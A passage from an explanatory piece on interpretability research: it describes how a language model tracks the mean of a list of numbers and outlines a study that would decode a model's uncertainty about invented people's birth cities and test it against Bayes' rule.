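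In a further experiment, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to 700, but its distribution widened and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. An observer that assumed a single fixed mean would have adapted much more slowly. After 300 of the new numbers, it would predict a mean of about 392 with a standard deviation of about 196. The researchers conclude that the model isn't an ideal observer under the standard assumptions. But an observer that expected occasional jumps, like the one in this list, would also adapt quickly.

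Of the four criteria, the study shows sensitivity to the distribution's parameters and, through steering, an effect on the output. Similar curves appeared in several other models. However, all the prompts were lists of numbers, and the steering experiments targeted the mean, changing the spread only as a side effect.

### What a full decoding study would require

To apply the decoding approach to facts, a researcher would start with a latent state that has a definite set of possible values, such as the city where someone was born. Nobody knows exactly what evidence about real people was in a model's training data, but a researcher could control the evidence by fine-tuning a model on documents about invented people.

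Suppose there are four possible cities, all equally common. Each document names the right city with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. One document that names Lisbon gives Lisbon a posterior probability of 0.70. Two independent documents that both name Lisbon give it 0.94. The most probable city is the same in both cases, but the correct uncertainty differs. Such a study would involve the following steps:

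1. Train a decoder to predict the true city from activations, without using the model's confidence ratings or labels for whether its answers are right. Compare decoders that assume different codes, and compare them with predictions from the output layer. Test them on people whose documents the decoder hasn't seen, using several wordings of the question.

2. Check that the decoded probabilities match the actual frequency of each city, and compare them with the correct posterior for each combination of documents. A mismatch could mean that the decoder is wrong or that the model learned the wrong reliability for the documents. The model's own answers can help to distinguish these.

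3. Separate uncertainty from other features of the training data. People with more documents will be more familiar to the model, so some people should have many documents that disagree about their birthplace and others should have a few that agree. Names, text lengths and topics should be unrelated to uncertainty. An untrained model and a baseline that uses only the text of the question would show how much the decoder gains from training.

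4. Use the decoded uncertainty to predict behaviour, including confidence ratings and decisions to decline. The predictions should improve on those from a fitted measure of token entropy, with both scored on the same questions. The relation should also hold for another latent state, such as a person's year of birth, and when the evidence is in the prompt instead of the training data.

5. Change the uncertainty in the activations while keeping Lisbon the most probable city, and test whether the model treats new evidence as Bayes' rule requires. If two earlier documents named Lisbon and the prompt contains a new one that names Porto, the probability of Porto should be 0.12. If the intervention makes the stored belief match what one earlier document would justify, it should be 0.44. The answer without the new document should still be Lisbon, and unrelated answers should not change.
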